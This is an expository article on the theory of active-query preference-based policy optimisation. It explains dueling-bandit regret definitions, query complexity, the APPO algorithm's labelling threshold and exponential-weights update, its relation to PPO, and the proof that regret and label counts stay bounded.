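# Regret and query complexity of active-query policy optimisation from preferences

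## The quantities being bounded: regret, queries and gaps

Active-query policy optimisation from preferences is a branch of machine learning that improves a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation, using judgements of which of two actions is better. It is "active" because the algorithm decides, for each pair, whether a judgement is worth requesting. The best-known application is training language models, where the situation is a prompt, the actions are possible answers, and the judge is a person who reads two of them. Theorists prove bounds on the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses by acting badly while it learns, and on its query complexity, which is the number of judgements it requests.

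The setting is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as reinforcement learning in which a human defines and refines the objective along the way, instead of an engineer writing a reward function beforehand. In the usual loop, the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. The developers fit a reward model (a function that scores answers) to many such marks and update the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The loop then repeats with the next prompt.

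Collecting human preference labels is the expensive step. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, note that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, learned from only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, which is tiny compared with the text used to pre-train it. Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, report 62,000 comparisons for zephyr-7b-beta, a small open chat model. Both groups ask how many of those labels a careful algorithm could have done without.

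### The loop as a bandit problem

In a bandit problem a learner chooses among actions again and again, and gets feedback only on what it chose. The loop above fits a variant called the contextual dueling bandit, which runs for T rounds. In round t:

1. A context x arrives (the prompt).
2. The learner picks two actions, y¹ and y², out of A possible ones (the two answers).
3. The learner decides whether to query, that is, to request a judgement of the pair.
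4. If it queries, it sees one bit, which records whether y¹ or y² won. If it does not, it sees nothing.

A whole answer counts as a single action here, regardless of its length. Ji and colleagues assume that prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Sekhari and colleagues let an adversary choose the prompts, so their guarantees cover more cases.

The judgements depend on a reward that the learner never observes. In the linear model, this reward is r(x,y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩, where the feature map φ turns a prompt and an answer into d numbers and θ* is a list of d weights. The learner knows φ but not θ*. For example, with d = 2, the features might be correctness and concision, with weights θ* = (0.8, 0.2). Answer *a*, with features (1, 0.5), then has reward 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Answer *b*, with features (0.5, 1), has reward 0.6, and answer *c*, with features (0.9, 0.4), has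 reward 0.8. The learner only has to estimate d weights, however many prompts and answers there are, so a label on one pair also gives information about unjudged pairs.

A link function σ converts reward differences into win probabilities, so that y¹ beats y² with probability σ(r(x,y¹) − r(x,y²)). The standard choice is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. An older form of the model assigns each option a positive strength μ, and option i beats option j with probability μᵢ/(μᵢ + μⱼ); setting μ = e^r makes the two forms equivalent. The difference between *c* and *b* is 0.2, so *c* wins about 55% of the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the better answer wins at most about 73% of the time. A single label is therefore weak evidence, and the bounds have to account for many repeated comparisons. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities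 unchanged, so a learner can only find out how good answers are relative to each other.

Some results don't need a reward function. Sekhari and colleagues work with a general preference function and require only that it be transitive (if *a* beats *c* and *c* beats *b*, then *a* beats *b*) and that swapping the two actions flip its sign. These conditions ensure that every prompt has a best answer. Without some such condition, preferences can form a cycle, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul warn in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), and it is then unclear what the learner should be measured against.

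### Three definitions of regret

Yue and Joachims (2009) named the dueling bandits problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, with search engines in mind. When a search engine interleaves the results of two ranking methods on one page, clicks show which method the user prefers, though they do not score the page's quality. Since the user sees results from both methods, it was natural to count both in the regret. Later work defines regret in other ways, and the choice of definition matters.

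Suppose the best available answer in one round is *a*, with reward 0.9, and the learner picks y¹ = *b* (reward 0.6) and y² = *c* (reward 0.8). Their rewards fall short of the best by 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

| What the learner pays for | Calculation | Regret in this round |
|---|---|---|
| First action only | 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average of both actions | (0.3 + 0.1)/2 | 0.2 |
| Better of the two ("weak" regret) | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.1 |

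Cumulative regret adds these amounts up over all T rounds, whether or not the learner requested a label. Sekhari and colleagues use the sum of the two shortfalls, 0.4 here, which is twice the average. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, also add up two terms, but each is the best option's chance of beating a chosen option, minus one half. In those units the same round has a regret of about 0.10. Yue and colleagues call their sum "strong regret", but *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) uses that term for the average, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it for the larger of the two terms.

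Better-of-two regret is never larger than either of the other two, as the table suggests. First-action regret is at most twice the average regret, so a bound on average regret also gives a bound on first-action regret. The converse fails, because a learner could choose a perfect first action and a random second one in every round, and have zero first-action regret while its average regret grows in proportion to T.

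Ji and colleagues bound first-action regret, but their algorithm APPO draws its second answer at random. If users see both answers, the difference from Sekhari and colleagues' two-action regret is substantial, though Ji and colleagues call it slight. They argue that a user who gets several candidate answers takes the one they like best, so only that one should count. But a user who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses noisily. Offered *b* and *c*, that user takes the worse answer 45% of the time and has an expected regret of 0.19, which is much closer to the two answers' average regret than to the better answer's regret. The first-action definition fits best where the second answer is used only for comparison and goes to a paid annotator.

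The definition also affects how much a learner can explore without adding regret. Under average regret, a round adds no regret only if both actions are optimal. With a single best action, that means comparing it with itself, which gives the learner no information. Under better-of-two regret, the learner can keep a good action in one slot and experiment in the other. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) uses this in an algorithm whose expected cumulative weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs. In a simulation with 50 actions, where the better action won each comparison with probability 0.8, the algorithm found the best action after about 500 comparisons.

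### Query complexity as a separate cost

Query complexity, written Query(T), is the number of rounds up to T in which the learner requests a label. In most of the dueling-bandit literature, the learner gets a label every round, so Query(T) is simply T. The idea of letting the learner choose when to request one comes from selective sampling in online learning, where a program classifies a stream of examples and decides for each whether to request the correct label.

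Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, treated labels requested and mistakes made as a "two-dimensional loss" and worked out roughly how one trades off against the other. Their learner sees predictions from N experts, one of whom is always right, and a mistake counts only when the learner predicts wrongly without requesting the label. If the learner follows the majority of the experts not yet ruled out and requests at most L labels on average, with L no more than N/3, an adversary can force at least 2T/(9L) expected mistakes over T rounds. For 9,000 rounds, that is at least 200 expected mistakes when L is 10 and 100 when L is 20.

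Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, made the decision to request a label depend on the learner's confidence. Their classifier requests a label with probability b/(b + |p|), where |p| is the size of its score for the example and b is a parameter. With b = 1, it always requests a label when the score is 0 and does so one time in five when the score is 4. With a well-chosen b, its expected number of mistakes, including those in rounds without a label, obeys the same bound as for the ordinary version that sees every label. Sekhari and colleagues, and later Ji and colleagues, achieved similar reductions in queries for pairwise preferences.

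Regret and queries are counted separately because they measure different burdens, which often fall on different people. Regret falls on the user who reads a poor answer, in proportion to how poor it is, whether or not anyone labels it. A query takes an annotator's time, and takes as much for two excellent answers as for two bad ones. Either number is also easy to make look good on its own. For example, a learner that never queries has a query complexity of zero but keeps making the same mistakes.

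Adding regret and the number of labels requires a weight p that converts each label into units of reward, and the choice of p can decide which algorithm has the lower total. Suppose one algorithm has regret 50 and uses 2,000 labels, and another has regret 150 and uses 500. At p = 0.01 the totals are 70 and 155, but at p = 0.1 they are 250 and 200. Some work on costly feedback fixes p in advance. Ji and colleagues report regret and the number of labels separately, so readers can choose their own p.

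### The gap, the slope κ and the Õ notation

How hard it is to learn from comparisons depends mostly on how small the gaps are between closely matched options. Yue and colleagues prove that finding the better of two options takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the amount by which the better option's chance of winning exceeds one half. Halving ε makes the number of comparisons about four times as large.

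The gap Δ summarises this in one number for a whole problem. Ji and colleagues define it as the smallest non-zero difference in reward between a best action and any other action, over all contexts. For the prompt above, with rewards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the smallest difference is 0.1. If a second prompt has answers worth 0.7, 0.7 and 0.65, then Δ for the two together is 0.05. The tie between the two best answers doesn't affect Δ, since zero differences don't count, but one near-tie on one prompt is enough to make Δ small for the entire problem. Sekhari and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires a unique best action for every context.

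If the gap Δ is positive, a round's first-action regret is either zero or at least Δ. The number of rounds with a suboptimal first action is therefore at most the regret bound divided by Δ. For example, if total regret is at most 20 and Δ is 0.05, there are at most 400 such rounds.

The second constant, κ, is the smallest slope of the link function over the reward differences that can occur. The slope measures how much a change in reward changes the chance of winning. For the logistic curve it is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 when two answers have equal rewards and falls as their rewards move apart. With rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 0.20, but a wider range can make it extremely small. Where the curve is flat, a real difference in reward barely affects the judgements, so the learner needs more of them to detect it. Some authors use κ for the reciprocal of this slope. *On the Complexity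 of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) does this, so its κ would be about 5 in the example above. The earlier regret bounds it quotes as Õ(κd√T) become Õ(d√T/κ) when κ is the slope.

The notation Õ(·) gives an order of growth and omits constants and logarithmic factors, though papers differ in which logarithms they omit. Ji and colleagues keep factors of log T, so any of their bounds without T does not grow with the number of rounds. Sekhari and colleagues omit these factors, and their gap-dependent bounds grow with log T. Because both omit constants, putting numbers into an Õ expression does not predict the regret or the number of labels.

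### Worst-case bounds, gap-dependent bounds and final policies

A worst-case bound has to hold for every problem in a class, including the hardest one for the chosen T. Such bounds typically grow like √T, as an example with two actions shows. If the actions differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² rounds with regret of up to Δ each, or about 1/Δ in total. Total regret also can't exceed ΔT, which is what the learner incurs if it picks the wrong action every time. Over 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.1 leads to regret of about 10, and a gap of 0.001 leads to at most 10. The worst case lies between them, at Δ = 1/√T = 0.01, where both expressions equal √T = 100. For contextual dueling bandits, *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) gives a worst-case bound of Õ(√(dT)) with a matching lower bound. At this rate, the average regret per round still shrinks towards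 zero.

A gap-dependent bound takes advantage of a large gap Δ. Lattimore (2018) motivates such problem-dependent measures by noting that worst-case regret obscures structure that matters in practice. Sekhari and colleagues prove both worst-case and gap-dependent bounds. Leaving out the number of actions and logarithms, their regret is at most of order min{√T, d/Δ} and their query count at most of order min{T, d²/Δ²}. Here d is the eluder dimension of the function class, a measure of how often a learner that has fitted all past data can still mispredict a new point; for linear functions it is about the number of features. Ji and colleagues prove bounds of Õ(d²/Δ) for first-action regret and Õ(d²/Δ²) for queries. Their algorithm has worst-case regret Õ(d√T) if it queries in every round, and the gap-dependent regret bound drops below that once T passes d²/Δ². The query bound has the same order,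 so, constants aside, the gap starts to improve the regret bound at about the same T at which the query bound first rules out querying in every round.

All of these statements concern the whole run. Someone who trains a model before release, with paid annotators reading the answers, may care only about the quality of the final policy. A "probably approximately correct" guarantee suits this goal. It means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stops after a stated number of comparisons and returns a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound gives a similar guarantee if prompts come from a fixed distribution, since keeping the policy from a randomly chosen round gives an expected shortfall of at most Regret(T)/T. But a method designed to find a good final policy may have high regret. Yue and colleagues observe that the most efficient methods for finding the best of many options,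 when every comparison counts equally, do badly on regret because they use too many comparisons on options far from the top.

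## How an algorithm chooses answers and decides when to ask

Active proximal policy optimisation (APPO) is Ji and colleagues' algorithm for contextual dueling bandits with a linear reward. Its rule for deciding which rounds to learn from comes from *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), and its policy update comes from *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

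### One round of APPO

Between rounds, APPO stores the labels received so far, a d × d matrix Σ that records which feature differences those labels covered, and a policy π that gives every answer a probability. At the start there are no labels, Σ is λ times the identity matrix, and π is uniform over the A answers. With φ¹ and φ² for the features of the two chosen answers, each round runs as follows:

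1. Estimate the reward weights, θ̂, from the labelled rounds only.
2. Draw a comparison answer y² uniformly at random from all A answers.
3. For every answer y, compute an optimistic estimate of its advantage over y²: D̂(x,y) = min{⟨θ̂, φ(x,y) − φ²⟩ + β‖φ(x,y) − φ²‖, 1}, where ‖·‖ is the width defined below.
4. Let y¹ be the answer with the largest D̂.
5. Compare the width of the pair, ‖φ¹ − φ²‖, with the threshold Γ.
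6. If the width is at most Γ, play the pair without a label and leave the estimate, Σ and π as they are.
7. If the width is above Γ, draw a new y¹ from π and request a label for the new pair. Add (φ¹ − φ²)(φ¹ − φ²)ᵀ to Σ, multiply each answer's probability by exp(ηD̂), and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

The user fixes λ, β, Γ and the step size η beforehand. The cap of 1 in step 3 reflects the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no true advantage can be larger. (The appendix of the same article uses a cap of 2, which affects only constants.)

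### Estimating the weights

Step 1 is regularised maximum likelihood. It looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero when there is little data. The estimate solves

λθ = Σ_τ [o_τ − σ(⟨θ, φ¹_τ − φ²_τ⟩)] (φ¹_τ − φ²_τ),

where the sum on the right runs over labelled rounds and o_τ is 1 if y¹ won and 0 if it lost. The square bracket is the difference between the result and the predicted chance of that result. Ji and colleagues print the equation with the opposite sign on λθ, but their proof uses the form above.

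Suppose there are two features, correctness and concision, with the true weights (0.8, 0.2) from the earlier example, and set λ = 1. A prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| Correct | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 |
| Concise | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.32 |

The learner already has 23 labels, all from pairs that differed by 0.6 in correctness and not at all in concision. In the Bradley–Terry model the more correct answer wins about 62% of such comparisons, so suppose it won 14 of the 23. Solving the equation gives θ̂ = (0.49, 0). The first weight is too low, mostly because of the penalty; without it the estimate would be 0.74. The second is exactly zero because the labels carried no information about concision. An algorithm that relied on this estimate alone would give concision no weight and might never correct the error.

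### The width of a pair

The width √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) measures how well past labels cover a pair's feature difference v = φ¹ − φ². In the example, each label adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the first diagonal entry of Σ. After n labels, Σ is diagonal with entries 1 + 0.36n and 1, so the pair with difference (0.6, 0) has width 0.6/√(1 + 0.36n).

| Labels on (0.6, 0) | Width of (0.6, 0) | Width of (0.3, 0) | Width of (0.6, 0.1) | Width of (0, 0.6) |
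|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.608 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.257 | 0.524 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.140 | 0.297 | 0.600 |
| 23 | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.221 | 0.600 |
| 98 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.141 | 0.600 |

The first pair's width falls to a threshold of Γ = 0.2 after 23 labels and to 0.1 after 98, so halving the threshold requires about four times as many labels. The width of the pair (0.3, 0) also shrinks, although nobody has judged that pair, because it differs in the same direction. The width of (0, 0.6) stays at 0.6 however many labels on correctness arrive. The width of (0.6, 0.1) is still above 0.2 after 23 labels because of the pair's small difference in concision.

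The width of a given pair does not depend on which answer won earlier comparisons or on whether the two answers seem close in quality. If the learner has many labels on the features that separate two answers, their width can be small even when their estimated rewards are nearly equal, and APPO then does not request a label. ADPO, the same authors' version for language models, uses the predicted reward difference instead. The 2024 preprint by Ji and colleagues prints the width test without the inverse. Under that formula, a pair's width would grow with every label on it, so the journal version has the formula that makes sense.

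The error bar on a pair's estimated reward difference is the pair's width times the confidence radius β. With high probability, the error in the estimate is no larger than this for every pair in every round. In the example, β = 1 is large enough. The estimate for (0.6, 0) is 0.29 and the true difference is 0.48, so the error is 0.19, and the width is 0.197. For (0, 0.6), the error is 0.12 and the width is 0.6.

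The thresholds above are unrealistically generous because the guarantee needs a larger β. Ji and colleagues' proof requires 2βΓ to be smaller than the gap Δ, and it always uses a β above 1/κ, which is about 5 for rewards between 0 and 1. If Δ is 0.1, Γ has to be below 0.01, and the pair (0.6, 0) needs about 10,000 labels rather than 23.

### Choosing the first answer

Suppose the random comparison answer y² is the plain one. With β = 1, the correct answer has an optimistic advantage of 0.29 + 0.20 = 0.49, and the concise answer has 0 + 0.60 = 0.60. APPO therefore picks the concise answer, but only because its error bar is so wide. Its true reward is less than half that of the correct answer. Under the principle of optimism under uncertainty, the algorithm tries an answer that might be very good, and the trial either confirms that it is or shrinks the error bar.

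The pair's width of 0.6 is above Γ = 0.2, so APPO requests a label. After a few labels on concision, the bonus for the concise answer would normally fall far enough for the correct answer to rank first. The chosen pair's width would then be 0.197, which is below Γ, so APPO would play the correct answer against the plain one without requesting a label.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the same threshold, but they used it to discard narrow rounds because their linear model is only approximately right. Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, receives a numerical reward in every round, so skipping a round saves no labelling. With a model error of up to ζ per observation, the error bars widen in proportion to ζ times the square root of the number of observations used. If the algorithm used every round, its error bars would eventually be too wide to be useful. Discarding observations that would add little information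 keeps the number used finite. Ji and colleagues saw that observations the algorithm will discard do not need to be labelled.

### The redrawn answer

DS-OFUL records the action that it tested. APPO does not, because step 7 replaces the first answer with a draw from π before requesting the label. If π is still uniform in the example, each of the three answers has a one in three chance:

- If APPO draws the concise answer, the label is about concision, which is what triggered the request.
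- If it draws the correct answer, the label covers a pair whose width is already below Γ.
- If it draws the plain answer, it compares that answer with itself. The result is a coin flip, Σ doesn't change, and the label is wasted.

Since y² is uniform, the chance of comparing an answer with itself is 1/A under any policy, which hardly matters with thousands of answers. The second case is more serious, because Ji and colleagues' bound on the number of labels relies on every labelled pair being wider than Γ. The tested pair is always wider than Γ, but the redrawn pair may not be, so the bound does not follow from the algorithm as printed.

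Labelling the tested pair, as DS-OFUL would, fixes this. The regret argument still holds, because the answer with the highest optimistic estimate falls short of the best by at most 2β times the pair's width. But the policy π would then have no role. Even in the printed version, π chooses answers only in labelled rounds and the rule in step 4 chooses them in the rest, so once the labels stop, APPO chooses answers using only its reward estimate.

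Ji and colleagues chose policy optimisation because it is tractable and close to how developers train language models in practice. Cai and colleagues had a stronger reason in their setting, where an adversary may change the rewards from one episode to the next. A policy that changes gradually isn't fully committed to the rewards from earlier episodes. APPO doesn't need this protection because the reward function in its setting never changes.

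### The exponential-weights update

After several labelled rounds, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(η × the sum of its D̂ values from those rounds). Answers that keep scoring well become more likely. In the example, the plain, correct and concise answers start out equally likely, and one update with η = 0.5 changes their probabilities to 0.28, 0.35 and 0.37.

Adding the same number to every answer's score on a prompt doesn't change the answers' probabilities, because the rescaling cancels it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses this fact to centre rewards on their average. In APPO, the estimated reward of the random comparison answer, y², therefore cancels out of the update unless the cap of 1 applies. The comparison answer still affects the update through the widths, so an answer can gain probability merely because it differs from y² in a direction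 with few labels.

The proof applies the update to every possible prompt, including those that have not appeared yet. An implementation could instead store the estimates from each labelled round and compute the probabilities when a prompt arrives. With K labelled rounds and A possible answers, this takes K × A score calculations per prompt, which is practical only when A is modest.

A step size η that is too small makes the policy slow to leave the uniform distribution, while one that is too large makes it change too much in response to single estimates. Ji and colleagues bound the combined regret from these two effects over K labelled rounds by 2ηK + (log A)/η, which is smallest at η = √(log A/(2K)). For three answers and 200 labels, that is about 0.05. Since K is not known in advance, they substitute an upper bound on it that grows like d/Γ², so their η is proportional to Γ.

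When Γ = 0, the test skips a label only if the two answers have identical features, so APPO requests one in practically every round. Ji and colleagues say that APPO then becomes a dueling-bandit version of Cai and colleagues' algorithm, with the worst-case regret of Õ(d√T) mentioned earlier. However, Ji and colleagues' formula for η gives zero in this case. The policy therefore stays uniform forever, and since every round draws its first answer from the policy, the regret grows in proportion to T. On the example prompt, it would grow by 0.28 per round. To get the √T rate, the user has to set η from the number of rounds, as Cai and colleagues do. For single-step tasks, they use η = √(2 log A/T).

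### How the update relates to PPO

Many developers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to update a language model once they have a reward model. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it for neural networks in general and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO and APPO are both meant to raise the expected score while keeping the new policy close to the previous one.

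In APPO this principle has an exact form. The new policy maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) D̂(x,y) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_t) under the new policy and measures how far it has moved. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero gives log π = log π_t + ηD̂ + a constant, which is the exponential update. Optimisation theorists call this a step of mirror descent. Cai and colleagues write that PPO solves the same problem at each iteration, but that is only loosely true of the method in common use.

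Most implementations of PPO use clipping to limit how much each update changes the policy. For an answer with a positive advantage, raising its probability stops improving the objective once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. If the answer starts at probability 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in that update brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82 and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74.

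That experiment did not test APPO's penalty, because Schulman and colleagues used KL(π_t ‖ π), which reverses the order of the policies in APPO and takes the average under the old policy. With the reversed order, the best new policy divides each old probability by η(m − D̂), for a suitable constant m, and no longer has the exponential form. *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls APPO's order essential for provable guarantees. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) uses APPO's order in a practical method with neural networks, replacing the exact step with several gradient steps.

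There is some evidence that the difference affects results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) tests PPO on a problem with 100 actions, where half have reward 0, one has reward 1 and the rest have about 0.5. PPO with clipping got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. If early samples miss the best action, clipping lets the probabilities of the mediocre ones grow by the full factor of 1 + ε each time, and the best action becomes less likely to be sampled. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, clipping still failed in 15% of runs, while PPO with the KL penalty in APPO's order succeeded in all 20. This is a toy problem, but it belongs to a class for which the KL version has a convergence proof.

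*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) connects the two kinds of PPO by proving that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the permitted range. This doesn't extend APPO's guarantee to PPO, though, because the exponential update comes from a penalty with one fixed strength for all answers.

Clipping is not the only part of PPO that APPO lacks:

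| PPO on neural networks | APPO |
|---|---|
| Several passes of gradient steps over each batch of samples | One exact update of every answer's probability |
| Clipped probability ratio | KL penalty of fixed strength |
| Advantages from sampled rewards and a learned value function | Optimistic advantages from a linear reward model, relative to a random answer |
| Optional entropy bonus, which favours varied actions | Bonus of β times the width |
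| In language-model training, a penalty for moving away from a reference model | None; the policy starts uniform |

The exact update also prevents APPO from running on a language model as it stands. Rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over all possible answers, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut that the company Moonshot used to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The shortcut replaces the logarithm of that sum with the average reward of a few sampled answers and fits the model to the result by regression.

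The shortcut changes the update considerably when the steps are large. For example, if 10% of the model's answers to a prompt are right, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η = 10, the exact update raises the share of right answers to 99.96% in one step. Xu and colleagues' formula for the shortcut gives about 75%. They show that the shortcut amounts to adding a second penalty on large changes in probability, which is strongest when the average reward is low. They also show that the shortcut is less sensitive to errors from small samples than fitting the exact update.

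## Why queries and regret can stop growing

Ji and colleagues state that if the gap Δ is positive and the learner knows its size, then with probability at least 1 − δ, APPO has regret Õ(d²/Δ) over T rounds and requests Õ(d²/Δ²) labels. Neither bound depends on T because the learner skips a label only when it already knows enough to pick a best answer. It can therefore lose reward only in rounds where it requests a label, and the number of those rounds is limited.

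The main bounds leave out κ, the smallest slope of the link function, although the proof in the appendix includes it. With κ included, the regret is Õ(d²/(κ²Δ)) and the number of labels is Õ(d²/(κ²Δ²)). For the logistic curve with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor 1/κ² is about 26. Halving the gap Δ doubles the regret bound and quadruples the query bound, while halving κ or doubling d quadruples both.

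The proof is easiest to follow for a slightly altered version of APPO that requests a label for the same pair it tested. The printed algorithm redraws the first answer before requesting the label, which leaves two gaps in the published proof.

### A cap on the number of labels

Each label narrows the pairs that resemble the one it judged, so the learner can't keep finding wide pairs forever. The elliptical potential lemma turns this into a count. Suppose a pair has feature difference v and width w just before its label arrives. The label changes Σ to Σ + vvᵀ, which multiplies the determinant of Σ by exactly 1 + w². Since the determinant starts at λ^d, after n labels it equals

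λ^d (1 + w₁²)(1 + w₂²) ⋯ (1 + w_n²).

The determinant is also the product of the d eigenvalues of Σ. If no feature difference is longer than L, these eigenvalues add up to at most dλ + nL². A product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so the determinant is at most (λ + nL²/d)^d. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that min{1, u} is never more than 2 log(1 + u), gives the lemma:

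Σ min{1, w²} ≤ 2d log(1 + nL²/(λd)),

where the sum on the left runs over the n labelled pairs. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) proves it with the same truncation at 1, which is there because the first few widths can be large. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) gives a version without the truncation and credits the result to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2011).

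APPO labels a pair only if its width exceeds Γ, so when Γ is at most 1, the left side is at least nΓ². The right side grows only with the logarithm of n, so n cannot be large. Ji and colleagues set λ = 1/B², where B is an upper bound on the length of θ*. Solving the inequality for n then gives

n ≤ 16dΓ⁻² log(3LB/Γ).

Zhang and colleagues first proved this cap for DS-OFUL, the algorithm from which APPO takes its threshold.

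The earlier example with 23 labels on correctness illustrates the lemma. With λ = 1, each label added 0.36 to one diagonal entry of Σ, so the determinant rose from 1 to 9.28. The widths fell from 0.6 before the first label to 0.201 before the last, and their squares add up to 2.40. Because every width is above Γ = 0.2, the sum must be at least 23 × 0.04 = 0.92, and by the lemma it can be at most 2 log 9.28 = 4.46.

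The widths don't depend on which option won each comparison, so the cap on queries would hold even if the annotators answered at random. The algorithm would then stop requesting labels even though the ones it had collected were worthless.

### How far off the estimate can be

To show that the learner can safely stop, the proof needs an error bar on its estimated rewards. Let p be the true probability that y¹ wins a labelled comparison and o the observed result, 1 or 0. Write Z for the sum of (o − p)v over the labelled pairs, which collects all the luck in the labels. The equation that defines the estimate θ̂ then rearranges to

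θ̂ − θ* = F⁻¹(Z − λθ*).

The matrix F is like Σ, except that it weights each label by the slope of the link function at a point between the estimated and the true reward difference. Each slope is at least κ, so F is at least κΣ, and inverting F introduces a factor of 1/κ.

The learner chooses its pairs in the light of earlier labels, which might seem to bias Z. It doesn't, because the decision to request a label comes before the label itself and so can't favour either result. A concentration inequality, also from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, bounds Z in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in any pair's estimated reward difference is then at most β times the pair's width, where

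β = (1/κ)(1 + √(2d log((1 + nL²B²/d)/δ))).

Up to logarithmic factors, β is of order √d/κ. It depends on the number of labels n, not the number of rounds T, so the cap on labels also keeps the error bars from growing. If the algorithm labelled every round, β would grow with log T.

Ji and colleagues' published radius, β, relies on the link function's slope being at least κ everywhere. But the logistic function's slope approaches zero as reward differences grow, and nothing keeps their estimate within the range of possible rewards. A standard remedy is to restrict the estimate to weights that predict possible reward differences, which at most doubles β. The radius also includes the term 4√(d log(3LB/Γ))/κ, carried over from DS-OFUL, where it covers errors in the linear model. APPO doesn't need this term because it assumes an exactly linear reward, yet the term makes up more than half of β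 when Γ = 0.01, LB = 1 and δ = 0.05.

### Why unlabelled rounds add no regret

Write r* for the best available reward on a prompt and y* for an answer that achieves it. Three facts about the optimistic advantage D̂ over the comparison answer y² are enough:

- For y*, D̂ is at least the true advantage, r* − r(y²), because D̂ is optimistic.
- For the chosen answer y¹, D̂ is at least as large as for y*, because APPO picks the answer with the largest D̂.
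- For y¹, D̂ exceeds the true advantage, r(y¹) − r(y²), by at most 2β times the width w of the pair (y¹, y²).

Together they give

r* − r(y¹) ≤ 2βw.

In an unlabelled round, w is at most Γ, so if 2βΓ is less than Δ, the chosen answer falls short of the best by less than Δ. By the definition of the gap, any suboptimal answer falls short by at least Δ, so the chosen answer is optimal and the round's regret is zero.

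The inequality does not include the width of the pair containing the best answer, y*, even though the learner may never have seen a label on anything like y*. If that width were large enough to matter, y* would have had the highest optimistic score, and the learner would have sent its pair to the annotator.

On the example prompt, the correct answer has reward 0.68 and the runner-up 0.32, so Δ is 0.36. With β = 1, the threshold Γ has to be below 0.18, so the earlier value of 0.2 was slightly too high for the guarantee. Lowering it to 0.17 raises the number of labels needed on correctness from 23 to 32. In general, since β is of order √d/κ, the threshold has to be of order κΔ/√d. Substituting this into the cap, which is of order d/Γ², gives the query bound of d²/(κ²Δ²).

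Zhang and colleagues tested how the threshold affects regret in a simulation of DS-OFUL. The simulation had 100 actions with d = 16 features each, a gap Δ of about 0.18 and a small error in the linear model, so Δ/√d was about 0.045. They averaged the results over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Threshold Γ | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (learns from every round) | 405 | 4.9 |
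| 0.02 | 327 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 412 | 22 |
| 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |

Regret stopped growing at the two small thresholds and kept growing at the two large ones, as the theory predicts. Results at 0.08 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 567, so the average doesn't show that some runs went much worse than others. Since DS-OFUL receives a reward in every round, the simulation tests only the claim about regret. The results also suggest that the theoretical error bars are wider than necessary. Zhang and colleagues tried β values of 1, 3 and 10, whereas their theorem's formula gives more than 30 for this problem.

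### Adding up the labelled rounds

The inequality r* − r(y¹) ≤ 2βw also holds in labelled rounds, but there w is above Γ and the regret can be positive. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret in any round is at most 1. Counting a regret of 1 for every labelled round would already give a bound independent of T, namely the number of labels, d²/(κ²Δ²).

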